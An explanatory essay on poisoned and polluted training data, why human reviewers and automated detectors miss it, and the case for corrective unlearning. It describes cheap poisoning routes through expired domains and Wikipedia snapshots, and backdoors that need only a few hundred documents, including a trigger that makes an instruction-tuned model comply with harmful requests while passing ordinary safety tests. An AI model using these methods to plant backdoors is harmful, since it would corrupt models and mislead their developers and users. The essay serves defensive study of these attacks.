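# Why polluted training data escapes detection, and the case for unlearning it

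## What polluted data, detection and unlearning mean

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers collect a training set, such as labelled photographs, emails marked as spam or legitimate, or billions of pages of web text, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs fit those examples. The algorithm cannot check whether the examples are correct, so it fits the model to wrong ones in the same way as right ones. Machine unlearning, one proposed remedy for wrong examples, changes a trained model so that chosen training items no longer influence it.

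### How training data ends up in a model

A neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots and image classifiers, consists of a long list of numbers called parameters. Training usually starts from random values. The algorithm feeds the network a small batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts many parameters slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this with the next batch. For a language model, the desired output is the next piece of text, so a document that gives the wrong boiling point for a solvent makes the wrong number a little more probable after similar words. A few hundred such documents make it much more probable. Deleting the documents after training does not change the model's behavior.

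A record in a database sits at an address, and deleting it leaves the other records unchanged. A training item has no such address in a neural network, because each parameter holds the accumulated shifts from an enormous number of items. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer can treat the training set like a database, but not the model. *Machine Unlearning* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why it is hard even to work out how much a single item contributed. Training involves chance, so two runs on identical data produce different parameters. Training is also incremental, so the shift from one item depends on the items before it and alters the shift from every item after it. Subtracting a bad document's own shift would therefore leave its effect on the later shifts in place.

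Some simpler models avoid this difficulty because, unlike large neural networks, they depend on the training data only through a small number of sums. Cao and Yang (2015) studied such models in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. For example, a basic spam filter counts how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail, so a developer can make it forget an email by subtracting that email's words from the counts. Cao and Yang reported that removing a polluted sample this way from a detector of malicious JavaScript took less than a second, while retraining the detector took more than a day.

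### Kinds of polluted data

Polluted data are training items that are false, mislabelled or manipulated, whether by accident or on purpose. Poisoned data are polluted items that someone planted to change the model's behaviour. The literature uses these terms less consistently. Cao and Yang wrote "pollute" where others wrote "poison", and *Efficient Repair of Polluted Machine Learning Systems via Causal Unlearning* (Cao, Yu and colleagues, 2018), which presents the repair system KARMA, also reserves "data pollution" for deliberate attacks. The wider sense, which includes accidents, is more practical because a developer often cannot tell whether an error was deliberate.

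**Accidental error** can pollute data without an attacker. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless, yet it appears in published scientific papers. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports a conjecture by Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent papers, that faulty digitisation may have merged the two columns of a 1959 article, where "vegetative" in the left column was directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. A team at the Queensland University of Technology later traced the phrase to the training data of language models, according to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*. The phrase now appears in chatbot answers too, and Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term* quotes the researchers as saying that such "digital fossils" are "nearly impossible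 to remove from our knowledge repositories".

Accidental errors can also be systematic. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu et al., 2024) describes annotators who misread the guidelines for telling two classes apart and so repeatedly make the same labelling mistake. Someone paid to mislabel those two classes could leave the same pattern of errors in the data.

**Indiscriminate poisoning** lowers a model's overall accuracy. Spam filters were an early target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an experiment with spam messages that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on those messages learned to associate ordinary words with spam and blocked so much legitimate mail that it was of little use. The taxonomy notes that developers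 can usually detect such damage by monitoring standard performance measures, although by then they have already paid for the training.

**Targeted poisoning** changes a model's answers on chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. Suppose the owner of a failing company gets items into the training set of a credit-rating model so that the model rates the company as sound. Every other company receives its usual rating, so a test on thousands of them reveals nothing. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) calls such attacks insidious because they hardly affect overall performance and are therefore harder to notice. A variant affects a whole subpopulation, such as all companies in one region.

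**A backdoor** is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues cite a demonstration in which researchers poisoned face-recognition systems so that physical objects such as sunglasses and earrings served as triggers. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. If 970 of 1,000 photographs with the trigger produce the attacker's chosen answer, the rate is 97%, but the model's accuracy on photographs without the trigger may be unaffected.

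Researchers disagree on whether backdoors are a separate class of attack. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) count them as a form of targeted poisoning, whereas *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists them separately, as do Vassilev and colleagues. Separating them is useful in practice because the attacker in the credit-rating case has to choose the company before training, while someone with a backdoor's trigger can add it to almost any input after the model is in use.

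### Measuring how much a search finds

Recall is the share of all polluted items that a reviewer or detector finds. Suppose a training set of 10 million documents contains 1,000 polluted ones (0.01%). If a developer runs a detection program over the whole set and it flags 900 of the polluted documents, its recall is 90%.

That figure doesn't count false alarms. The false-positive rate is the share of clean items wrongly flagged as polluted. At a rate of 1%, the program flags 99,990 of the 9,999,000 clean documents. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are polluted, here 900 out of 100,890, or about 0.9%. A reviewer would read more than a hundred flagged documents for each polluted one. Because there are 9,999 clean documents for every polluted one, even a 1% false-positive rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. With recall held at 90%, the numbers are as follows.

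| False-positive rate | Clean documents flagged | Polluted documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,990 | 900 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9,999 | 900 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 900 | 47% |

Overall accuracy is useless here because a program that never flags anything classifies 99.99% of the documents correctly and has a recall of zero.

The discovery share, α, is the number of polluted items the developer has identified divided by the number present. It can be far lower than the detector's recall. At the 1% false-positive rate, if staff have time to read only a random 10,000 of the 100,890 flagged documents, they will confirm about 89 polluted ones, for an α of roughly 0.09. The developer could instead discard everything flagged without reading it. This loses about 1% of the clean data, which may be acceptable before training. Goel and colleagues have in mind a different approach,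 in which the developer rigorously checks a random sample of the whole dataset. Reading 100,000 of the 10 million documents this way would uncover about ten polluted ones, for an α of 0.01.

Only experimenters can compute α, because they plant the polluted items themselves and know the total. Outside the laboratory, that total is unknown.

### Unlearning without a complete list

The identified items that a developer hands to an unlearning method form the deletion set. The most direct way to be rid of them is retraining from scratch: training a new model on the dataset without the deletion set. Wang and colleagues write the training algorithm as A, the full dataset as D and the items to be erased as Dₑ, so that retraining yields the model A(D \ Dₑ). An unlearning procedure U starts instead from the finished model M, and its standard aim is

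U(M, D, Dₑ) ≃ A(D \ Dₑ),

that is, a model that matches the retrained one, preferably at a small fraction of the cost. Some methods meet this standard exactly by arranging the original training so that only parts of it need repeating. Others adjust the existing parameters and match the retrained model only approximately. The saving matters because, as Bogen and colleagues observe, retraining is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models.

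With generative models, "unlearning" has acquired a second meaning, the suppression of unwanted outputs. For example, a filter can block the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" without removing the training data's influence on the model. Bogen and colleagues insist on distinguishing removal from suppression. They also warn that a model generalises from everything it was trained on, so it may still produce outputs resembling data that its developer removed. Removing every document that contains a false claim therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will never make the claim.

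The field developed around privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists both the regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act as sources of deletion requests. Machine-learning researchers commonly read Article 17 as covering trained models as well as stored files, though Bogen and colleagues describe that reading as very much up for debate. Either way, a privacy request specifies which data to remove, so the deletion set is complete by construction. Retraining without those data fully satisfies the request, and the remaining difficulty is the expense.

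A developer facing pollution has no such list. Internal monitoring turns up some bad items, an outside tip may reveal others, and an unknown number stay in the data. Goel and colleagues coined the term "corrective unlearning" for undoing the harm from polluted data when only part of it has been found. They object to retraining because it keeps the undetected pollution. In the running example, if the deletion set holds 89 polluted documents, the new model trains on the other 911. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) restates the consequence that the retrained model is no longer the standard an unlearning method should try to match.

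### The argument

The case for repairing the model can be set out in five numbered steps:

1. Large training sets contain enough polluted data to matter.
2. People who review the data miss most of it.
3. Automated detectors miss too much of it as well.
4. Removing only the items that were found does not cure the model.
5. Therefore the trained model itself must be repaired.

The following sections test each step against what researchers have measured. The first step depends on both the number of polluted documents and their potency, since a thousand in 10 million are a problem only if so few can change what the model does. The second and third steps concern recall, and "too much" in the third can't be defined without knowing how many missed documents it takes to affect the model. Whether the fourth step holds depends on the same number. If a backdoor needs 500 poisoned documents to take hold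 and the developer finds 600 of 1,000, retraining without those 600 would remove the backdoor, because only 400 would remain.

Besides the other four steps, the fifth requires an unlearning method that can achieve with part of the list what retraining cannot, and that does acceptably little damage to the model's other abilities. Without one, a developer might do better to discard whole sources of suspect data and train again.

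## How much polluted data there is, and how little does harm

Claims about how much training data is polluted come in three kinds. Some researchers have counted the bad items in a real dataset. Others have worked out how much of a dataset an outsider could have altered, without altering any of it. The remaining claims are suspicions based on somebody's motive or a model's odd answers. A figure of 0.01% may therefore be the share of the data found to be bad in one study and the share that an outsider could have altered in another.

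The percentage of polluted data is also a poor measure of harm by itself. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) notes that modern neural networks tolerate large amounts of random label noise, but tiny amounts of deliberate noise can produce targeted mistakes. Random errors push a model's parameters in many directions and partly cancel out, while a few hundred items that all teach the same wrong lesson don't.

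### Pollution measured in real datasets

One of the clearest measured cases of polluted data seems to have been an accident. CC3M, a 2018 dataset, lists about 3.3 million captioned web images. Developers use it to train CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with text. For *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, ranked the images by how isolated they were in its internal representation, and inspected the top-ranked ones by eye. They found placeholder pictures reading "this image is no longer available", which still carried the captions of the lost photographs. They also found 798 near-identical pictures with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon", about 0.03% of the 2.3 million pairs they had managed to download.

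Huang and colleagues suspected that the cake had become a backdoor without anyone planning it. They searched for a small pattern that would redirect a model's answers, and report that the search recovered the birthday cake. They then pasted the recovered pattern onto photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and it worked on 92.38% of them with their own model. A second pattern worked on 98.92% with a public model from the open-source project OpenCLIP, trained on the larger sister dataset CC12M. A search of this kind can also find patterns that fool a model with no backdoor, so the success rates are weaker evidence than the recovered pattern's likeness to the cake. The count of 798 is from CC3M and can't be used to estimate how often the cake occurs in CC12M.

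The cake example only partly fits the definition of polluted data, because each of the 798 captions may well be accurate and the harm comes from the repetition. Someone who checked the pairs one at a time would have no reason to reject any of them.

Huang and colleagues also removed the most isolated 10% of a deliberately poisoned copy of CC3M and trained a new model on the rest. Its accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, which they take as a sign that a considerable proportion of the data in web datasets is noise. That is plausible, but removing a tenth of the data can also be harmless if the removed images resemble those that remain.

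Datasets like CC3M contain links to images, so each developer has to download the images again, and some may have changed since the dataset was made. Carlini and colleagues compared the original CC3M images with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, and 1.8 million of those had changed. In LAION-400M, a set of about 408 million image links, they counted 183 million images that had changed noticeably by August 2022. Much of this change is probably harmless, since websites routinely resize and recompress their pictures, but nobody has checked all of the changed images against their captions.

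Machine-written text and fabricated research papers are harder to count, partly because it is unclear which of them count as pollution. A correct explanation of photosynthesis teaches a model nothing false, even if a machine wrote it. But the birthday cake example suggests that accurate items can do damage if enough of them are alike, and software can produce near-copies with little effort. A fabricated paper is polluted even if its conclusion is true, because it reports experiments that never took place. Counting all machine-written pages would overstate the pollution if most of them are accurate, but counting only false pages would miss the harm from repetition.

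### What an outsider could have altered

Carlini and colleagues studied whether an attacker could get items into the datasets that developers use, which earlier research had mostly assumed. They examined two routes and did not poison any data themselves.

One route depends on expired domains. An image dataset may link to a domain whose owner has stopped paying for it, and whoever buys that domain decides what later downloads receive. The buyer can't change the captions, which are fixed in the dataset's index. Carlini and colleagues checked which domains had expired and were for sale, and added up the images those domains hosted. The last column below shows their minimum percentages multiplied by the size of each dataset.

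| Dataset | Release | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Images this represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | about 190 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 747,000 |
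| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 232,000 |

Older datasets generally have a larger share of their images on domains that are for sale, because more of their domains have lapsed. Newer datasets are so large that even a small share is many images. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 41,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and even on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

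Control over the images matters only if people still download them and the altered images affect a model. Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains for each dataset, logged the requests, and answered each with an error message. They identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of cases, the model misclassified a chosen photograph as the category they had picked. In a similar test, the attack made a safety filter classify a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

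Their other route is through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but many developers train on periodic snapshots, which are taken on a predictable schedule and keep whatever an article contained when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated from 18 months of edit histories that malicious edits could have reached 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They acknowledge that anyone would be unlikely to reach these shares in practice, because Wikipedia limits the rate of edits and blocks abusive accounts.

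These figures describe 2022 and 2023, and some of the gaps have since closed. After a warning from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six of the datasets began publishing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that no longer match if a file changes. Anyone downloading the images can discard those that don't match. For CC3M, though, this would mean discarding the 1.8 million changed images, well over half of those still online, along with any poisoned ones. Three datasets released after the first version of the warning, including Falcon RefinedWeb, still had no hashes.

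Hashes also can't help with a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original, and text datasets contain a good deal of such material. The Pile is a public collection of text for training language models. A team at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, sorted its 22 parts by how easily someone could have added misinformation to them. The team rated seven as vulnerable, including Common Crawl (raw web pages), GitHub and Stack Exchange. It rated Wikipedia as stable because volunteers moderate it, but noted that a well-timed edit could still get through.

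### Attacks that people suspect

Because the attack cost $60 and had been possible for years, Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had carried it out. They searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. Among CC3M domains with more than ten images, they found one match, which a domain-name speculator had bought and which answered every image request with an advertisement. Anyone who downloaded CC3M after that sale received advertisements paired with unrelated captions. This polluted the data, though apparently the new owner didn't intend to affect a model. In LAION-400M, they inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images, and found nothing malicious.

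The search covered only two datasets and one method of attack, and in CC3M it left out domains with ten images or fewer. For LAION-400M, it relied on numerical summaries of what the images looked like because there was no copy of the original files. An attacker can alter an image while keeping its summary nearly the same.

It is hard to prove that propaganda aimed at chatbots has affected them through their training data. Suppose a website publishes thousands of articles with the same false claim and a chatbot later repeats it. The model may have learned the claim during training, or it may have found one of the articles through a web search, in which case unlearning would not help. To tell which happened, a tester would have to switch off web access and ask the question again, ideally to versions of the model from before and after the articles appeared. Even a model that repeats the claim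 offline may have learned it from ordinary news reports that quoted it. The number of articles on such a site is therefore evidence of an attempt to influence chatbots, but does not by itself show that the attempt succeeded.

### A fixed number of documents

Whether these small shares are dangerous depends on how many poisoned items it takes to harm a model. Earlier studies of language models usually measured the attacker's resources as a percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That makes large models look safer, because developers train them on more text and the attacker must poison more of it to reach the same percentage.

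Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of model size and dataset size. For each combination, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions in the data. They repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

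The planted backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured this effect by the output's perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict and so rises sharply for random words. They counted an increase of 50 over the model's ordinary output as a clear success. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough to implant the backdoor. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but was not visibly better protected.

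The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Their share of a dataset with T tokens is 420,000 / T, which halves each time the dataset doubles. The last column below shows how many documents the attacker would have needed if success had required poisoning 0.1% of the data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
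|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

If the same count were enough for a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, about one token in 24 million would be poisoned. No one has tested this. The experiments show only that the required number stayed nearly constant in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

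Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the poison's smaller share of the training data and explain why the clean text doesn't dilute its effect. The trigger probably matters too. If the trigger phrase occurs almost nowhere else in the training set, the clean documents contain hardly anything that would teach the model to respond to it differently.

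Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for other behaviours. They taught Pythia, a partly trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of their share. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant, so that a trigger made Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, so an ordinary safety test would not have detected the attack.

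Suppose the 1,000 poisoned documents in the earlier example teach a backdoor like the gibberish one. If the developer finds 700 and retrains without them, the remaining 300 are still enough for the backdoor, by these counts. To get down to 100, the developer must find 900, a discovery share of 0.9. If the attacker had planted only 250, the developer would need to find only 150, a share of 0.6. Without knowing the total, the developer can't tell which target applies.

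The figure of 250 may not hold for every backdoor. Gibberish and a change of language are simple behaviours, and a more complicated one may need more examples. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, by an amount that depended on how they had introduced it. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the rest of the process that turns a model into a product, and they describe earlier evidence on this as inconclusive. Their experiments therefore show that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor during training, but not that it would still work in a finished chatbot.

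### False medical articles in The Pile

Plain misinformation can reach any user who asks about a subject it covers, whereas a backdoor needs someone to supply the trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated a misinformation attack on The Pile. They had a language model write false medical articles, replaced part of the training text with them, and compared the resulting models with clean ones. According to the paper's supplement, the team trained its own models, with 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters. NYU Langone's summary of the work incorrectly says the misinformation went into GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are much larger.

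In the 1.3-billion-parameter models given the heaviest doses, 0.5% or 1% of the training text contained misinformation. The team then looked for the smallest dose that still did measurable harm, which was 0.001% for the 4-billion-parameter model, trained on about 105 billion tokens. At that dose, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. Generating 50,000 such articles cost under $100, according to the paper's supplement.

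To judge harm, the team gave each model short openings to continue, such as the name of a medical concept followed by "risks". People then read hundreds of the resulting passages and marked the harmful ones. These passages are closer to what a patient would see than an exam score is, but the results depend on the readers' judgement and a limited number of samples. TechSpot reports that the poisoned models also did worse on medical subjects that the false articles had not covered. If so, checking only the targeted subjects would underestimate the damage.

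On standard benchmarks, the poisoned models did as well as the clean ones. The tests included questions from medical licensing and entrance exams, questions about research abstracts, and two general tests of language and common sense. Most of them are multiple choice, while the harm appeared in free text. The medical tests also cover a broad range of topics. One has 272 questions, so changing the answer to a single question about vaccines would move the score by less than 0.4 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The models' small size may also have hidden the harm. Models this small often do poorly on professional exams, and if a model is mostly guessing, its score has little room to fall.

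Alber and colleagues express the amount of false text as a percentage of the training data. TechSpot quotes their estimate that an attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That estimate scales up the 2,000 articles in proportion to the training text. If the finding of Souly and colleagues carried over, 2,000 might be enough for the larger model too. It may not, because the clean data contains almost nothing that counteracts a secret trigger, whereas every accurate page about vaccines counteracts a false claim about them, and a larger dataset contains more such pages. An experiment that kept the number of false articles fixed while the model and dataset grew would settle the question.

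The team also proposed a defence that checks the model's output without changing the model. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from a passage and splits each into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "aspirin", "may treat", "headache". A program then matches these to the closest terms in a knowledge graph, here a table of 416,302 relations among 21,706 medical concepts, largely drawn from the research literature. If the graph doesn't contain the resulting claim, the program flags it. A separate step handles negation, because otherwise the program would read "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" as saying that aspirin does treat it, fail to find that claim in the graph, and flag a true statement as false.

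On whole passages, the check had a recall of 91.9% and a precision of 80.3%. The paper's abstract gives the recall and an F1 score of 85.7%, which is the harmonic mean of recall and precision. The supplement adds that the check classified 78.1% of passages correctly. Together, these figures imply that roughly 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. Let h be the share of test passages that were harmful. The check missed 8.1% of those, or 0.081h. It correctly flagged 0.919h, and because 19.7% of all its flags were wrong, the false flags amount to 0.919h × 0.197 / 0.803, or about 0.225h. The two kinds of error add up to 0.306h, which must equal the 21.9% of passages it classified wrongly, so h is about 0.71.

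The 80% precision thus depended on a test set in which most passages were harmful. If only 5% of a model's passages were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 8%, or eleven or twelve false alarms for every correct one. The check flags true statements as errors when they are missing from its graph, and no graph can contain every fact. Hospitals might still use the check to prompt human review, but it would raise too many false alarms to block text automatically.

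Alber and colleagues also tried three common ways of improving the poisoned models' answers: an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, extra context from 23 million research abstracts, and further training on 16,407 medical questions with answers. None significantly reduced the harmful output. They call these tests rudimentary, and their models were not trained to follow instructions, so a modern assistant might benefit more. They also tested the further training on a model with a much larger dose of misinformation, 0.1%.

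### Why so few attacks have come to light

A sceptic can reply that most of this happened in laboratories, and that if poisoning is so easy, one would expect some confirmed victims by now. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset when they wrote, and Souly and colleagues stress that they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product.

Given this absence, crude attacks are unlikely to be common, because a widely used model that suddenly produced gibberish or gave plainly dangerous medical advice would attract attention. The absence also suggests that people who can poison data often prefer to do something else. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers already buy expired domains to spread malware, steal user data or show advertisements, all of which pay immediately. Someone who poisons a dataset must wait for a developer to use it, hope that the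 effect survives the later stages of training, and then find a way to profit from it.

The absence counts for more if an attack would probably have been discovered. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a backdoor, and an audit finds nothing. If the audit would catch 90% of backdoors, the chance falls to about 2%. If it would catch only 10%, the chance falls only to about 18%. The experiments above suggest that ordinary testing is closer to the 10% audit for the attacks that matter most. The backdoored Llama model behaved normally without its trigger, and the poisoned medical models kept their exam scores.

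The birthday cake backdoor shows how long polluted data can go unnoticed. CC3M came out in 2018, and researchers downloaded it in full at least 29 times a month during the year that Carlini and colleagues monitored it. Huang and colleagues reported the backdoor in 2025, after building a detector and checking its highest-ranked images by hand.

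## Why human reviewers miss most of it

Huang and colleagues had software to point them to the birthday cakes. A reviewer without such help can miss a polluted item by never opening it or by reading it and seeing nothing wrong. These two causes have different remedies. A larger staff can read more of the data, while training and extra time help each reviewer recognise polluted items.

### Coverage and sensitivity

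Coverage, c, is the share of the polluted items that reviewers read. Sensitivity, s, is the chance that they recognise a polluted item once they have read it. If a dataset contains P polluted items, reviewers read cP of them and recognise about s × cP, so the discovery share is, on average,

α = c × s.

Reviewers who choose documents at random read about the same share of the polluted documents as of the whole dataset. If they read a tenth of the ten million documents in the running example, they see about 100 of the 1,000 polluted ones, and if they recognise half of those, they find about 50. Software that puts suspicious documents first can raise the share of polluted documents they read without any extra reading.

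Because α is a product, it can't exceed either of its two factors. To get below the threshold for the gibberish backdoor, a developer had to find 900 of 1,000 poisoned documents. That is impossible if reviewers read less than 90% of the poisoned documents or recognise less than 90% of those they read. If both rates were 95%, reviewers would find just over 900.

Reading ten million documents at two minutes each takes about 333,000 hours, or 167 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. A large company could pay for that, but the running example is a small dataset. A dataset of 10 trillion tokens, at 1,000 tokens per document, has ten billion documents and would take about 167,000 person-years to read.

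A developer can have people read an entire fine-tuning set. Souly and colleagues used between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples in their fine-tuning experiments, and one person could read 10,000 in about two months. When reviewers read every example, how much they miss depends only on their sensitivity.

For larger datasets, developers can audit a random sample. In the running example, a sample of 10,000 documents contains one polluted document on average, but the chance that it contains none is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 37%. If the dataset held only 250 polluted documents, that chance would be 78%. Even if the reviewer overlooks nothing, a clean sample of 10,000 rules out (at 95% confidence) only a polluted share above roughly 0.03%, which is 3,000 documents in this dataset.

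Audits are much better at showing that a dataset has a problem than at listing the bad items. A sample of 30,000 documents has a 95% chance of containing at least one of the 1,000 polluted ones, and one person could read it in six months. If that person recognises only half of the polluted documents they read, the sample must be twice as large for the same chance of finding one. Finding one gives the developer a reason to look further, and perhaps a pattern to search for, but the other 999 are still in the data.

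Reviewers with limited time must also trade coverage against sensitivity. In 10,000 hours, they could read 300,000 documents at two minutes each, and if they caught 30% of the polluted ones, they would find about nine. If they spent 20 minutes on each document and looked up its claims, they might catch 90%, but they would read only 30,000 documents and find about three. A developer who wants a few examples should therefore have people skim. But even skimming every document would find only 30% of the polluted ones, so a developer who needs to find 90% would need reviewers to read everything slowly, which would take about 1,670 person-years.

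### What people notice in altered images

The sensitivities in that example are invented, but *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) measured real ones for images. Designers of attacks often claim that people can't see their alterations, but they seldom check. Liu and colleagues reproduced 20 published attacks on six image datasets, including road signs, house numbers and ordinary photographs, and asked computer science students at three institutions to judge the results. They collected 1,526 responses containing 30,369 judgements. Ten of the attacks implant backdoors. The other ten fool a model that has already been trained by altering its input, so those images would not normally appear in a training set.

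In one version of the questionnaire, students saw each altered image beside its original. In another, they saw three clean images from the same dataset and then judged new images one at a time. In the third, they had no images for comparison. The table shows the share of altered images they flagged, and the last row shows their false alarms.

| Alteration | Beside the original | After three clean examples | With no examples |
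|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in one area (backdoors) | 92.7% | 89.0% | about 90% |
| Faint noise over the image (backdoors) | 70–80% | 70–80% | 70–80% |
| Faint noise over the image (attacks on finished models) | 62.0% | 49.4% | 49–61% |
| Change to the whole image, such as a colour filter | 72.9% | about 50% | 53.7% |
| All attacks | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Clean images wrongly flagged | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |

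The students noticed most of the supposedly invisible alterations, which is evidence against the claim that reviewers miss most polluted items. In the version with three clean examples, they took a median of only 66 seconds to review 20 images. At that pace, one person could look at all 3.3 million images in CC3M in about a year and a half. Liu and colleagues argue that the attacker faces a dilemma, because an alteration too faint for people to see is often too faint for a model to learn as a trigger.

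Some attacks avoided the dilemma. Students flagged only 17.8% of slightly warped images after seeing three clean examples. They flagged 98.6% of images with an Instagram-style colour filter when they could see the original alongside, but between 33% and 39% when they couldn't, because a filtered photograph looks ordinary on its own.

People who review web data rarely have the originals, and a developer who had them could compare the files automatically, so the two right-hand columns are the relevant ones. Their false alarms are a problem. At the 12.5% false-alarm rate, people reviewing ten million images, 1,000 of them altered, would flag about 622 of the altered images and 1.25 million clean ones. The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the material. It stayed below 5.5% for the large photographs of ImageNet but reached 48.8% for a dataset of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, many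 of which look odd even unaltered.

Students who had seen no examples flagged more of the altered images than those who had seen three. Liu and colleagues conclude that unfamiliarity with a dataset doesn't make attacks easier to hide. But the students without examples also flagged more of the unaltered images, and they were no better at telling the two apart. The gap between their hit rate and their false-alarm rate was 44 percentage points, compared with about 50 for the students who had seen three examples.

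The choice of reviewers mattered even more. Liu and colleagues first tried to run the side-by-side comparison on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, at $0.50 per questionnaire. The workers called about half of the pairs different, whether the images were identical or had nothing in common. Liu and colleagues blamed fraudulent workers or bots and stopped after 200 questionnaires. A developer who hired such reviewers could have all of its data reviewed and still find nothing.

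The students also knew that they were looking for something. *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (Kelly, Flanery and Chamon, 2024) tested people who did not. An image-scaling attack exploits the way training software shrinks pictures before a model receives them. A reviewer sees a dog with some stray dots, but the shrunken copy shows a cat. Participants read that a colleague's image classifier did badly at telling cats from dogs, looked at some of its training images, and ranked the likely causes. Every image contained an exaggerated form of the attack.

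Most of the 78 eligible participants correctly suspected the training images. Five mentioned noise in the images, and two (3%) said someone had tampered with them. Others thought the dogs had too many cat-like features or the sample was biased. When Kelly and colleagues later explained the attack, almost half said they had considered that possibility, which is hard to reconcile with their written answers.

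After the explanation, participants took a quiz with three attacked and four clean images. On average, they marked 57% of the attacked images and 37% of the clean ones. That is a large improvement on 3%, although the two tasks aren't strictly comparable, because participants had to make a diagnosis in the earlier one and only choose among pictures in the quiz. Most participants were students with little industry experience. Simply showing reviewers the shrunken copies might help more than training, since they would see the cats.

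### Whether expertise helps

Some polluted items look wrong only to someone who knows the subject, so a developer might hire specialists. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) tested three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience. The radiologists diagnosed 80 CT scans of lungs, spending around ten minutes on each, without being told that software had added signs of cancer to 30 of the scans and removed them from another 30.

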